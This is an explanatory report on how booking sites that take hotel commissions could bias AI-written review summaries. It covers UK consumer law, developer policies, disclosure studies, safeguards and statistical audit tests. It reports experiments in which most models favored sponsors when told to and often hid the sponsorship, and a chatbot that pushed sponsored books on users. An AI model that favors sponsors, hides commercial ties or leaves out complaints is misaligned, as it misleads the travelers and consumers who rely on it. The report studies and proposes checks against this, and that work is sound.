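British law comes closest to covering AI summaries directly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans publishing "consumer review information" in a misleading way. The ban took effect on April 6, 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it, gave businesses another three months to adjust, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA puts fake reviews and endorsements in UK under spotlight* (2025).

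The term covers anything a business derives from reviews. The CMA's guidance on the ban, *Fake reviews* (2025), lists "overall summaries" as an example, along with star ratings and rankings. It also tells sites that find fake reviews to correct any AI-generated summaries the fakes affected.

Under the guidance, a site also misleads consumers if it accepts commission from a business in return for greater prominence in rankings based on reviews. This example again concerns rank, but the guidance presents it as one illustration of a broader ban. *Fake consumer reviews*, from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), lists giving positive reviews more prominence than negative ones as misleading. A summary that gave more prominence to paying hotels' positive reviews than to their negative ones would be hard to defend.

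British sites also have to look for problems without waiting for a complaint. The CMA expects them to assess the risk of publishing misleading review information, take reasonable steps to prevent it and check regularly whether those steps work. Most of its suggestions, such as watching for many reviews from one address, are designed to catch fake reviews and wouldn't reveal bias that the site's own summarizer introduced when summarizing genuine ones. The CMA's *Reviews*, a shorter guide for review sites, also tells them to prominently disclose any commercial relationships with the businesses they list.

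The penalties could be much larger than LendEDU's. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, so a site with £1 billion in turnover could owe up to £100 million. Actual fines have been smaller. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports just over £11.8 million in fines between April and October 2026.

One open case may show how the CMA treats a site whose own system presents the businesses it lists too favorably. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* announced investigations of five companies in March 2026, including the food delivery platform Just Eat. According to A&O Shearman's *CMA targets fake online reviews in expanding consumer enforcement programme*, the CMA is examining whether a delivery platform's rating system inflated the star ratings of certain restaurants and grocers. Star ratings and summaries are both review information,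 so a finding against the platform would be relevant to summaries.

When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) repeated that ordinary consumer law applies to AI products, which would include AI review summaries. No regulator in the US, the EU or the UK appears to have published a decision against such a summary.

### What AI developers let a deployer ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules on which of a deployer's instructions their models should follow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets a deployer restrict the model to certain tasks or topics but not turn it against the people using it. Claude is supposed to refuse to help a deployer break consumer protection law in ways that harm users. The constitution also counts creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits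 using Claude to write fake reviews.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gave deployers more discretion in its February 2025 version, since revised. It treated deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying, but a deployer could override that default with an explicit instruction. Deployers could not override a stricter rule against steering users through selective emphasis. However, that rule concerned the model's own agenda, and the wish to please paying hotels is the booking site's.

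Both documents are written mainly for conversations, so they don't fit summaries well. A booking site's software sends the model a batch of reviews and stores the paragraph it returns. The traveler who reads that paragraph the next day never talks to the model. Suppose the site asks for "a short, upbeat overview of what guests enjoyed" when a hotel pays 20%, and for "a balanced summary" when it pays 15%. Each request looks innocent, and a model that handles one hotel at a time can't tell that other hotels got different instructions.

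These documents also describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but they don't guarantee that behavior. In the airline experiments, most models favored sponsors when asked to and often failed to disclose the sponsorship.

OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that the company labels ads and displays them apart from the answer. This promise covers only ChatGPT, not a booking site that builds a summarizer on one of OpenAI's models.

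Anyone can check whether ChatGPT's ads are labeled, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether its answers are independent. OpenAI reports that the ads haven't affected its measures of consumer trust, but this isn't evidence of independence, because people may keep trusting answers whose bias they can't see. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could know that a model trained to earn advertising revenue still puts accuracy first.

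Outsiders could compare the answers in the free version, which has ads, with those in the more expensive subscriptions, which don't. But a difference might only reflect different models or settings, and if advertising influenced both versions equally, the comparison wouldn't show it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any outside audit. The promise still has some legal force, because a company that publicly claims independence and secretly sells influence would be in much the same position as LendEDU.

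### Where selective emphasis escapes

Most of these duties apply when a business pays for a higher rank or when someone makes a false statement. Few cover a summary with two sentences on the Larkspur's helpful staff and three words on its noise. Neither a label saying "written by AI" nor a full explanation of how the site ranks its hotels would change that imbalance.

General deception law already covers selective emphasis when the omission is serious. The FTC judges the overall impression a text creates, European and British law prohibit misleading omissions, and the British ban on misleading review information extends to summaries. If a site hid reports of bedbugs because a hotel paid extra, American, European and British regulators would have grounds to act under existing law.

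The reply is weaker when the favoritism is slight. Suppose 10,000 paying hotels each have enough noise complaints to justify a mention. The summarizer mentions noise for 70% of them, but would have done so for 80% if they hadn't paid. The favoritism removed a warning from 1,000 summaries. But 3,000 summaries lack the warning, and 2,000 of them would have lacked it anyway, so nobody can show that payment changed any particular summary.

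The FTC could challenge the practice as a whole, but it would need a reason to open an investigation and a comparison that the site is best placed to make. Its case would be simpler if the site had advertised its summaries as unaffected by payment, because the ten-point difference would contradict that claim. A site's lawyers might therefore advise it not to make any promises about neutrality.

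## Safeguards for a deployer that summarizes its own clients

Existing law is unlikely to catch slight favoritism, so preventing it depends mostly on how a booking site produces its summaries. The safeguards range from adding one line of text to changing how the site earns its money. Nobody has compared them directly, so they are listed here from weakest to strongest based on how well each would still work at a site that wanted to favor its clients.

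### Disclosing the payment beside the summary

The site could print "This hotel pays us a 20% commission" under the Larkspur's summary, as American business channels make stock analysts disclose their conflicts of interest. The disclosure costs almost nothing, but it works only at the last stage, when the traveler reads the summary, and only if the traveler knows how much to discount what it says.

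Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people discount too little and that disclosure can make the advice itself worse. Students guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds. An adviser who had examined the jar closely sent each of them a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation gives the full results:

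| Adviser's interest | Average advice | Average guess | Average error | Guesser's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4. The guessers didn't discount the suggestions enough to make up for this, and their average error grew by 30%. The average guess of $18.14 looks nearly perfect only because high and low guesses canceled out. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

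The same team repeated the experiment with Pittsburgh house sale prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. Sah later replicated this study and again found that advice was more biased after disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on the accuracy of the guesses. When she combined the two studies, the people receiving advice were financially worse off with disclosure. She has also found settings in which disclosure made advice less biased.

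A commission disclosure on the page can't affect an AI summarizer that never sees it, but it may make the employees who write the summarizer's instructions worry less about an upbeat summary. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that 52% of people followed an adviser's bad recommendation when the conflict of interest was hidden and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it, partly because refusing felt like an accusation. That pressure seems less likely to affect a traveler reading a screen, who has no adviser to offend.

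Labels haven't done much against AI salesmanship either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot tried to sell the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% when an ordinary search page listed them near the top. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the chatbot lowered the share only to 55.5%, a decrease that could be due to chance.

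Readers may understand a disclosure and still not know what to do with it. Lab Manager's *Study* describes an experiment in which 78% of a group of scientific reviewers said they had read and understood the authors' conflicts of interest, yet the disclosures didn't change their recommendations. Leslie John, who led the experiment, pointed out that nobody tells reviewers how to correct for a conflict. A booking site could do better by publishing a measured effect, such as "summaries of hotels that pay 20% mention noise 3 percentage points less often", though correcting the summaries would be better than disclosing the difference.

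Loewenstein and colleagues did find that disclosure worked, but only when people received biased and unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and the bias was obvious. Slight favoritism doesn't meet the last condition. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, similarly object that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is lying more obviously than is realistic.

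A label also becomes useless if it appears everywhere, as it would on a site where every hotel pays commission. *Position* (2026), a paper on commercial influence over AI answers, recommends labeling only answers that rest on sources with clear commercial ties and testing the labels on users first. For the booking site, that suggests marking only the hotels that pay more than the standard rate.

### One published set of instructions

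To protect the instruction stage, the site could write one set of instructions for all hotels, publish it, and label each summary with the version used. This would prevent the site from quietly asking for "a short, upbeat overview" of one hotel and "a balanced summary" of another. American rating agencies already have to publish their methods.

There is some evidence that readers respond more to seeing a chatbot's instructions than to a label identifying it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the label. When people also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. Those instructions were alarming, though, and a booking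 site's would probably look dull, so publishing them would mainly help outsiders who want to rerun the summarizer.

Publishing the instructions gives up some secrecy and allows some gaming, since hotels could coach guests to use the phrases that the instructions favor. Publication also fails if the site actually uses different instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit. Identical instructions also don't correct for reviews that the site removed earlier or for a model that training has already biased.

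A single set of instructions still has to be good. "Write a balanced summary" is vague, so Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, told models to count the positive and negative reviews first and then reflect those numbers. They tested this on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews, with each set evenly divided, three-quarters positive, or three-quarters negative.

The gains from counting were small. For the four larger models, counting reduced one measure of unequal treatment on the lopsided sets by about 4% to 9% when the instructions also asked the model to be fair, be unbiased or think step by step. Counting without such a request made that measure 1% to 3% worse. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, often did worse with counting, and in one example it skipped the count.

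Supplying the true counts worked best. A booking site can do this easily, because it has already counted the themes in each hotel's reviews.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that summaries may be less accurate for badly reviewed hotels. With ordinary instructions, the gap between the mix of opinions in the summary and in the reviews was more than three times as large for mostly negative sets of reviews as for mostly positive ones. Models that lean positive would produce this pattern. Better counts could reduce such a general positivity bias, but they wouldn't reveal whether the site treats paying hotels differently.

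### Hiding the hotel's identity from the model

To keep the model from identifying clients, the site can send it only approved fields, such as review text and dates, and withhold everything about payment. The site can also replace the hotel's name with "the hotel" and use ordinary software to restore the name afterward. Finance researchers similarly mask company names so that a model won't rely on information about the company from its training data.

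Withholding the payment data is easy and has no obvious drawback, but masking names can remove information the model needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict credit downgrades from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. Masking names and numbers made the predictions worse, even for calls after the model's training data ended. More than half of the loss came from models reading the same passage differently. For example, a plan to lay off 10,000 workers is bad news from a struggling retailer but may be good news from a profitable technology company, and the masked text doesn't show which kind of company it is. Similarly, a complaint that the Seaview Hotel has no view of the sea loses its point without the name. The site should therefore leave prices and other numbers in place.

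Masking is also incomplete. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), an automatic tool missed 10% to 13% of the mentions of named people, places and organizations, and it was more likely to miss rare names. A booking site can search for each hotel's exact name, but guests also mention the owner, the street and the rooftop bar above the old post office, and such details can be enough to identify the hotel. CyberInsider's *LLMs can break online pseudonymity and identify users across platforms* reports that an AI system matched 226 of 338 people to their anonymous online accounts after researchers had removed explicit identifiers.

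Recognizing the Larkspur is harmless if the model has no information that the Larkspur pays 20%. The danger comes from clues that correlate with payment, such as the name of a chain whose hotels nearly all pay extra.

Hiding identity also does nothing about earlier stages, such as the removal of the Harbor House's mold reviews.

### Keeping revenue out of tuning and release decisions

Under this safeguard, the people who tune the summarizer would have no access to commission data, and sales staff would have no say in which version the site releases. American rules impose a similar separation on credit analysts. The site would choose a version based on its factual errors, the complaints it omitted and whether guests later found its summaries accurate.

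When the team chooses a version, it shouldn't see revenue by client, total bookings, or the number of complaints. Total bookings and complaint counts can also reward flattery.

The site gives up money by doing this. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year in commission, and one version of the instructions would raise that by 0.4% because it plays down hotel noise. A team that never sees the sales figures might choose the other version, which would cost the site $4 million a year. The site also loses some useful knowledge, because account managers often know when a hotel has fixed a problem. They could submit that information through the same form as everyone else.

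Separation fails when commercial staff can still influence the team responsible for the summaries. S&P's commercial staff pressured its analysts in 2017 despite the rules. At a booking site, an executive who sees bookings fall could ask the team for "more engaging" summaries. Keeping a written record of every request from outside the team makes this harder, but the same executive probably controls the team's budget.

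### Correcting errors in both directions

All hotels should have the same correction form, the same deadline and a reviewer who can't see what they pay. Guests should be able to use the form too. These rules protect the correction stage from favoritism, but they don't make hotels report errors that flatter them.

In the earlier example, reports from 1,000 paying hotels left 40 harmful errors and 100 flattering ones, for an average tilt of 0.06 points. If the site also checks 100 of the summaries at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution readings, it will find about 4 harmful errors and 10 flattering ones. Fixing them leaves about 36 harmful errors and 90 flattering ones, so the tilt falls only to about 0.054 points. The site would have to check every summary to remove the tilt this way.

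The checks are more useful for measuring the problem. Ten flattering errors and four harmful ones would be a sign that the process favors hotels, and the site could then look for the cause. The site should also retrain the model only on errors from the random checks, because hotels mostly report errors that harm them. The main drawback is the time the checkers need. The safeguard fails if they read too few reviews to notice what the summary leaves out.

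### A minimum coverage rule for serious complaints

The site could list complaints that a summary may never omit, such as bedbugs, mold, food poisoning, theft and injury. Software would count these complaints in the reviews and block any draft that left out one it had found. Product safety warnings are the nearest precedent, because they cover dangers that most buyers never meet. The check runs on the finished draft, so it catches an omission whether it came from the instructions, the training or the choice of draft.

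The threshold should account for how many reviews a hotel has. Suppose the site requires a mention after three reports of bedbugs, and one guest in 1,000 reports them by mistake. A hotel with 200 reviews would average 0.2 false reports and have about a 0.1% chance of reaching three. A hotel with 5,000 reviews would average five and have about an 88% chance. Requiring at least three reports that also make up at least 1% of reviews solves this, because the larger hotel would then need 50.

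Under that rule, 12 reports in the Larkspur's 200 reviews are enough to count. The Harbor House would have to get 10 of its 12 mold reviews removed to fall outside the rule. Counting removed reviews too, unless the site can show they were fake, would prevent that.

Hotels lose bookings under the rule, sometimes unfairly, since a rival could post three false reports about a small hotel. Vague wording can also defeat the rule. "A few guests mention cleanliness" technically covers bedbugs, so the rule should require summaries to name the problem and give the number of reports, as in "12 of 200 guests reported bedbugs."

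Most complaints are not serious enough for the list and need a broader measure. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) estimates how well a summary covers each review from the probability that the review supports each sentence of the summary. It then compares the coverage of negative, neutral and positive reviews with the average. If one summary covers negative reviews 5 points less than average and another covers them 5 points more, each is uneven, but the differences cancel out. If both cover them 5 points less, the summarizer consistently underrepresents negative reviews.

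Li and colleagues trained three small models to prefer more balanced summaries. On Amazon reviews, the consistent lean fell by 78% to 84%, but the unevenness within individual summaries fell by only 14% to 26%. Training didn't make the summaries noticeably worse in other ways, while instructing the models to be fair clearly did for two of them. A site could adopt the same measure, but a summary that balances opinions evenly can still omit 12 of 200 reports, so the measure can't replace the list.

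### Outside summarizers paid from a pool

The safeguards so far leave the site in charge of its own summaries. A stronger arrangement would randomly assign each hotel to one of several independent companies, which would write the summary. Each company would receive the same fixed fee per summary from a common pool. The precedent is the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, and this arrangement would need the same unannounced rechecks.

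These safeguards need not be expensive for the site. Suppose 500,000 hotels each need four summaries a year, at $0.25 per summary. That costs $500,000, and having people recheck 5% of the summaries at $5 each costs another $500,000. The total is 0.1% of $1 billion in commission. The loss of control would matter more to the site, since it could no longer adjust the summaries whenever it redesigned its pages.

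This protects every stage from extracting themes to correcting errors, but the site would still decide which reviews to send and where to put the finished text. If the site also ran the pool, the companies would have a reason to please it, so an outside body, such as a consumer organization, should hold the money and make the draw. If all the companies used the same language model, they would share its general positivity bias.

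### Ending the payment link

The strongest safeguard is to stop taking money from the businesses in the summaries. The deployer could charge users instead, as credit rating agencies once charged investors. But a traveler who spends $1,000 a year on hotels brings a booking site $150 at a 15% commission. A subscription would have to cost about that much to replace the commission, and most people would use a free site instead.

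A cheaper option is for the deployer to keep the commission but charge every hotel the same rate. This removes most of its reason to favor one hotel over another, but not its reason to flatter them all. Another partial step is to sell clearly separate advertisements, as Google and OpenAI do.

A site that took no money from hotels would still have to deal with general positivity bias and fake reviews. Its paying readers might also want favorable summaries, as insurers apparently wanted favorable private credit ratings.

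### How far a deployer needs to go

Some people would require only disclosure and rely on competition for the rest. Travelers can switch sites easily, and a site that has to publish its arrangements may avoid the worst ones. Loewenstein argues in Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014) that doctors are unlikely to accept a free pen if they will have to disclose it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another experiment with coin jars and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

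That argument holds when customers can eventually tell who misled them, as people guessing the number of coins in a jar can, but travelers rarely find out. Booking sites also compete for hotels' business, which could reward sites that flatter hotels.

A second view is that internal separation is enough if someone audits it. The site has the reviews, the instructions and the payment data, so an auditor with access can rerun the summarizer and compare the results. This option also keeps the people who understand the product in charge of it. The main objection is that the site chooses and pays the auditor, which shifts the conflict of interest to the auditor. Separate subsidiaries didn't stop Indian rating agencies from favoring their consulting clients.

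The third view is that only a change in who selects and pays the summarizer will work, because every internal rule depends on managers who profit from breaking it. The Gujarat results support this, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn against letting disclosure replace efforts to eliminate conflicts of interest. However, the Gujarat results may not fully apply to summaries, which lack the single right answer that a chimney reading has. In biomedicine, where disclosure is also the usual remedy, Graham et al. (2025) call for more evaluation of the alternatives.

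The choice depends mainly on whether an auditor can reliably detect slight favoritism. If so, audited separation achieves most of what outside summarizers would, with less disruption, as long as the site can't pick its auditor. If not, the site's promises offer little assurance, and the only real protection is to change who pays.

### A complete arrangement for the booking site

A site that pays for audited separation could divide the work as follows.

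| Duty | Who holds it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same removal rules to all reviews | Moderators who don't work with sales | Every removed review, with the rule it broke and who asked for its removal |
| Keep payment data away from the model | Engineering manager | The exact input behind each summary |
| Publish one set of instructions | Summaries editor | Dated versions, with the version number on each summary |
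| Approve new versions without revenue figures | Summaries editor, whose bonus doesn't depend on commission | A signed note with all the test results that the editor saw |
| Include serious complaints | Summaries editor | Complaint counts for each hotel, and a reason for every exception |
| Handle corrections equally | Corrections desk that can't see what hotels pay | Each request, decision and waiting time, plus the results of random checks |
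| Mark hotels that pay more than the standard rate | Head of product | Dated copies of the pages |
| Test for favoritism | Outside auditor | The full report, published without the site's approval |
| Protect the budget and act on the findings | A committee of the board | Minutes and a published reply to each report |

A consumer organization would draw the auditor's name from a list of qualified firms. The site would pay a fixed fee for three years in advance, so it couldn't drop the auditor after one bad report. The auditor would need the payment data that the summaries team lacks.

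Records help only if nobody can rewrite them later. Each night the site could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of the day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The auditor could then confirm months later that the logs are the originals, without keeping its own copy.

The arrangement also needs a consequence for violations. The contract could provide that outside summarizers take over for at least two years if two audits in a row find favoritism or if the site refuses access. The site would agree to this before knowing the audit results, when it is easiest to accept.

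Suppose the Larkspur's manager objects to the sentence "12 of 200 guests reported bedbugs" and threatens to take the hotel's 20% commission elsewhere. The account manager can only pass the objection to the corrections desk. The desk counts the reports, finds 12 and leaves the sentence unchanged. If the hotel shows that an exterminator has since treated the rooms, the desk can add that fact, as it would for a hotel that pays 15%. The log contains the request, the evidence and the decision. The auditor can compare them with how the desk handled a similar request from the hotel across the street.

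## How to detect small differences in favor of clients

An outside auditor of a booking site has one main quantity to estimate: how much more favorable a hotel's summary is, on average, because the hotel pays, with the reviews held fixed. For n hotels with source material M₁ to Mₙ,

average favoritism = (1/n) × Σ [S(Mᵢ, 1) − S(Mᵢ, 0)].

If every hotel on the site pays, the 1 can stand for a 20% commission and the 0 for 15%.

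At any moment the Larkspur either pays or doesn't, so the site shows only one of the two terms. The tests differ mainly in how they estimate the other term.

### Turning a summary into a number

The auditor first has to decide what to count as favorable. Four measures are practical:

| Measure | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How positive the wording is | Different programs give different answers |
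| Coverage | Whether the summary mentions each serious complaint | Someone has to list the complaints first |
| Order | How much of the text comes before the first complaint | Needs a special rule when no complaint appears |
| Hedging | Whether "a few guests" describes 50 complaints out of 200 | Needs accurate counts from the reviews |

Sentiment is the easiest measure to automate, but it can be very unreliable. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) scored 29,616 AI summaries of care records with two sentiment programs. Their scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. One program rated longer summaries more positive, and the other rated them more negative. Rickman rejected a third program because it scored texts differently when only the person's gender changed. A sentiment program might react to hotel names in the same way, so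 the auditor should first test it on sentences that differ only in the hotel's name.

People agree more about whether a summary includes a fact than about how fair it is. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three people checked whether each summary contained particular facts. Their agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Li and colleagues asked people which of two summaries was fairer, agreement on a similar scale was only 0.40. Asking whether a summary mentions bedbugs is therefore better than asking how favorable it is.

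For ordinary complaints, the auditor can adapt Li and colleagues' estimate of how well a summary covers each review:

lean toward negative reviews = average of [p(d, S) − p̄(S)] over the negative reviews d.

Here p(d, S) is the estimated probability that summary S covers review d, and p̄(S) is the average over all the hotel's reviews. Li and colleagues drop the sign when they combine the results for different kinds of review, because they want to know how uneven the coverage is. An auditor should keep the sign, because it shows whether the summary underrepresents complaints (negative) or overrepresents them (positive).

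Language models can do the scoring, but they favor some kinds of text. Min and colleagues found that models were biased when they evaluated their own summaries, so the auditor should use a different developer's model. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked nine small models to choose between human and machine summaries of the same text. The models rarely chose the human one, and many choices depended on which summary came first. Fang and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the model changed its choice. If account managers edit only clients' summaries, a model that prefers machine writing might score those summaries lower and hide the favoritism.

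The auditor should also test the scoring on summaries with complaints deliberately removed. Maier and colleagues' scoring errors all made models look more honest than they were, and this test can catch such errors early.

### Why one summary proves nothing

Suppose the summarizer mentions the Harbor House's mold in 60% of drafts if the hotel doesn't pay and in 55% if it does. It then leaves the mold out of 40% of drafts in the first case and 45% in the second. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the site favored clients in this way, and then saw a summary of a paying hotel without the mold, should raise that estimate only to about 11%.

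Generating a second draft with the payment removed doesn't settle the matter either. Even if payment has no effect and each draft has a 60% chance of mentioning the mold, exactly one will mention it 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Omissions are also normal. The best of the eight models that Min and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, covered only 55% of the key facts in English texts.

The auditor therefore has to compare averages, and needs enough summaries for a small difference to stand out from chance. Researchers often plan for 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing language models that also works here. For two separate groups of hotels it becomes

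hotels per group = 7.85 × (variance in one group + variance in the other) / difference².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², before rounding, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

A yes-or-no measure that is "yes" with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). To distinguish 60% coverage from 55%, the auditor needs

7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 summaries per group.

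For sentiment, a standard deviation of 0.177, taken from Quan and Shen's Tripadvisor data, and a difference of 0.02 give

7.85 × 2 × 0.177² / 0.02² ≈ 1,230 summaries per group.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of summaries needed to detect it. Distinguishing 60% coverage from 59% would take about 37,800 summaries per group. A large booking site has that many, but a small review site may not.

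### The identity-swap test

An auditor who can run the summarizer can produce both terms for the same hotel:

1. Save a copy of the reviews of several hundred hotels.
2. Run the summarizer twice on each hotel's reviews, marking the hotel as a client once and as a non-client once, and changing nothing else.
3. Score both summaries without knowing which is which.
4. Subtract the non-client score from the client score, and average the differences.

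The uncertainty depends only on how much these differences vary:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of hotels).

This removes the variation between good and bad hotels, so the test needs far fewer summaries. Imagine that out of every 1,000 hotels, both summaries mention a complaint for 500, only the non-client version does for 100, only the client version does for 50, and neither does for 350. Coverage is 60% without payment and 55% with it, as before. The variance of the differences is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the auditor needs

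7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 463 hotels.

A paired design needs 926 summaries, compared with 3,060 for two separate groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 in real data from 40 comparisons between language models.

Kotawala also warns about a common mistake in these calculations. People may use a calculator designed for separate groups, then adjust the answer for pairing by multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation. With three of the five tools or formulas Kotawala compared, this gives about half the right number. Here it would give about 232 hotels, and the test would have only about a 51% chance of detecting the favoritism.

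Because the model's wording varies, the auditor can also generate several drafts of each version and average their scores. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers to each question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But ten drafts for each of 100 hotels don't count as 1,000 independent observations. In a reading test where many questions concerned the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what it would be if the questions were unrelated. Hotels in the same chain may need a similar correction.

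### What earlier swap tests found

Rickman's study is a good model for the procedure. A language model rewrote notes about the care needs of older people in London, changing the person's gender in each one. Rickman removed notes that would no longer make sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences didn't match in number or length. Four models then summarized the remaining 617 pairs at six lengths.

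Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health in its summaries of men. In one example, a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while a woman with the same notes had "subsequent health complications". The average difference in sentiment was only 0.007 on one program's scale from 0 to 1 and 0.042 on the other's, so a small average can include some serious omissions. Rickman found just 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma mostly left details out of the women's summaries rather than inventing them in the men's.

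Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarize 70 requests, such as loan applications, while changing the applicant's age, gender and background. They then masked the words that revealed these details and asked whether someone should approve the request, judging only from the summary. They found almost no difference. Only one of their 64 comparisons was significant, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. An auditor could use the same step by asking whether a traveler should book the hotel, judging only from a masked summary.

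The same two models did treat groups differently when Huijzer and Chen asked them to approve or reject the original requests. Favoritism in decisions therefore doesn't always carry over to summaries, so the airline experiments may not apply to hotel reviews.

### What a swap can miss

The test covers only the steps that the auditor reruns. If the site has already removed four reviews that mention mold at the Harbor House, both versions start from the same incomplete set, so the test won't detect the removal. It also misses favoritism in choosing drafts or correcting errors unless the auditor repeats those steps.

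A model may also favor clients without seeing payment data, if it has learned to recognize chains that usually pay. Changing the payment field will then have no effect. Changing the hotel's name may reveal the problem, but the model may also respond to the name for reasons unrelated to payment. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search ranked the same page lower under an invented brand name than under a real one. If the auditor replaced a famous paying chain with an unknown hotel, this preference for familiar brands could look like favoritism toward clients.

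A better version would put the same reviews under the names of ten paying chains and ten equally well-known non-paying ones. The auditor should treat this as a sample of 20 names, however many reviews each name receives, because one unusually popular chain could otherwise determine the result.

### Regression on published summaries

An outsider who can't run the summarizer can still compare the published summaries of clients and non-clients, as long as the comparison accounts for differences in their reviews. A simple regression for coverage is

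coverageᵢ = α + θ × clientᵢ + effect of complaint bandᵢ + β × other featuresᵢ + errorᵢ.

The client variable is 1 for hotels that pay and 0 for the others, and θ is the estimated favoritism. A complaint band groups hotels with similar shares of complaints.

The bands keep a difference in quality between paying and non-paying hotels from looking like favoritism. Drexler and Polacek similarly sorted bonds into 20 bands by interest rate instead of assuming that risk rose in a straight line.

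The auditor doesn't need to know how well each hotel is run, because the summarizer uses only the source material. But a few numbers can't fully describe 200 reviews. Two hotels may each have 12 complaints about mold, but guests at one mention a spot in the shower while guests at the other describe a black ceiling. If non-paying hotels tend to have the more alarming complaints, that difference will show up as favoritism in the regression. The regression's results will also be wrong if the published reviews differ from the ones the summarizer used.

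### When a hotel starts or stops paying

Following the same hotels over time removes the differences between them that don't change. The auditor compares hotels that start paying with hotels whose status stays the same:

estimate = (new clients after − new clients before) − (others after − others before).

If coverage of noise complaints falls from 62% to 54% for new clients and from 61% to 58% for the others, the estimate is −8 − (−3) = −5 percentage points. Subtracting the second group's change accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as a new language model. If each hotel's results before and after have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 1,530 hotels per group, about as many as a comparison of separate groups at one time.

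Hotels choose when to start and stop paying. One that has just renovated may join to attract guests around the time its complaints fall, and one in decline may stop paying as its complaints rise. Both changes would look like favoritism, so finding that summaries become less favorable after hotels leave is weaker evidence than it seems. The auditor should compare each summary with the reviews available at the time, and check whether the two groups were already diverging before the payments changed.

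A change that hotels didn't choose makes a better test. Drexler and Polacek measured each insurer's exposure to the new capital rule by the bonds it held when regulators announced the rule, because insurers could adjust their holdings before it took effect. If a booking site ended its 20% commission in one country, the auditor could compare the hotels that were paying it on the day of the announcement with similar hotels elsewhere.

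The method can't detect favoritism that begins before the first payment. For example, a site might flatter hotels it hopes to sign up and keep their summaries unchanged once they join.

### Complaints and refunds after the stay

Baghai and Becker used defaults to test whether paying companies deserved their credit ratings, and an auditor could use refunds or complaints in much the same way. Among hotels with equally favorable summaries, guests at clients should have no more trouble than guests at non-clients. Drexler and Polacek's regression for defaults suggests the form

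refundⱼ = α + θ × clientⱼ + effect of summary bandⱼ + β × other featuresⱼ + errorⱼ,

with one observation for each stay and a band for each level of favorability. A positive θ means that clients' summaries promise more than the hotels deliver. Unlike a swap, this can reveal problems that the site hid by removing reviews.

Refunds are rare, so the test needs a lot of data. The auditor needs about 21,100 stays per group to distinguish a refund rate of 2.0% from 2.4%, and more if many of the stays are at the same hotels.

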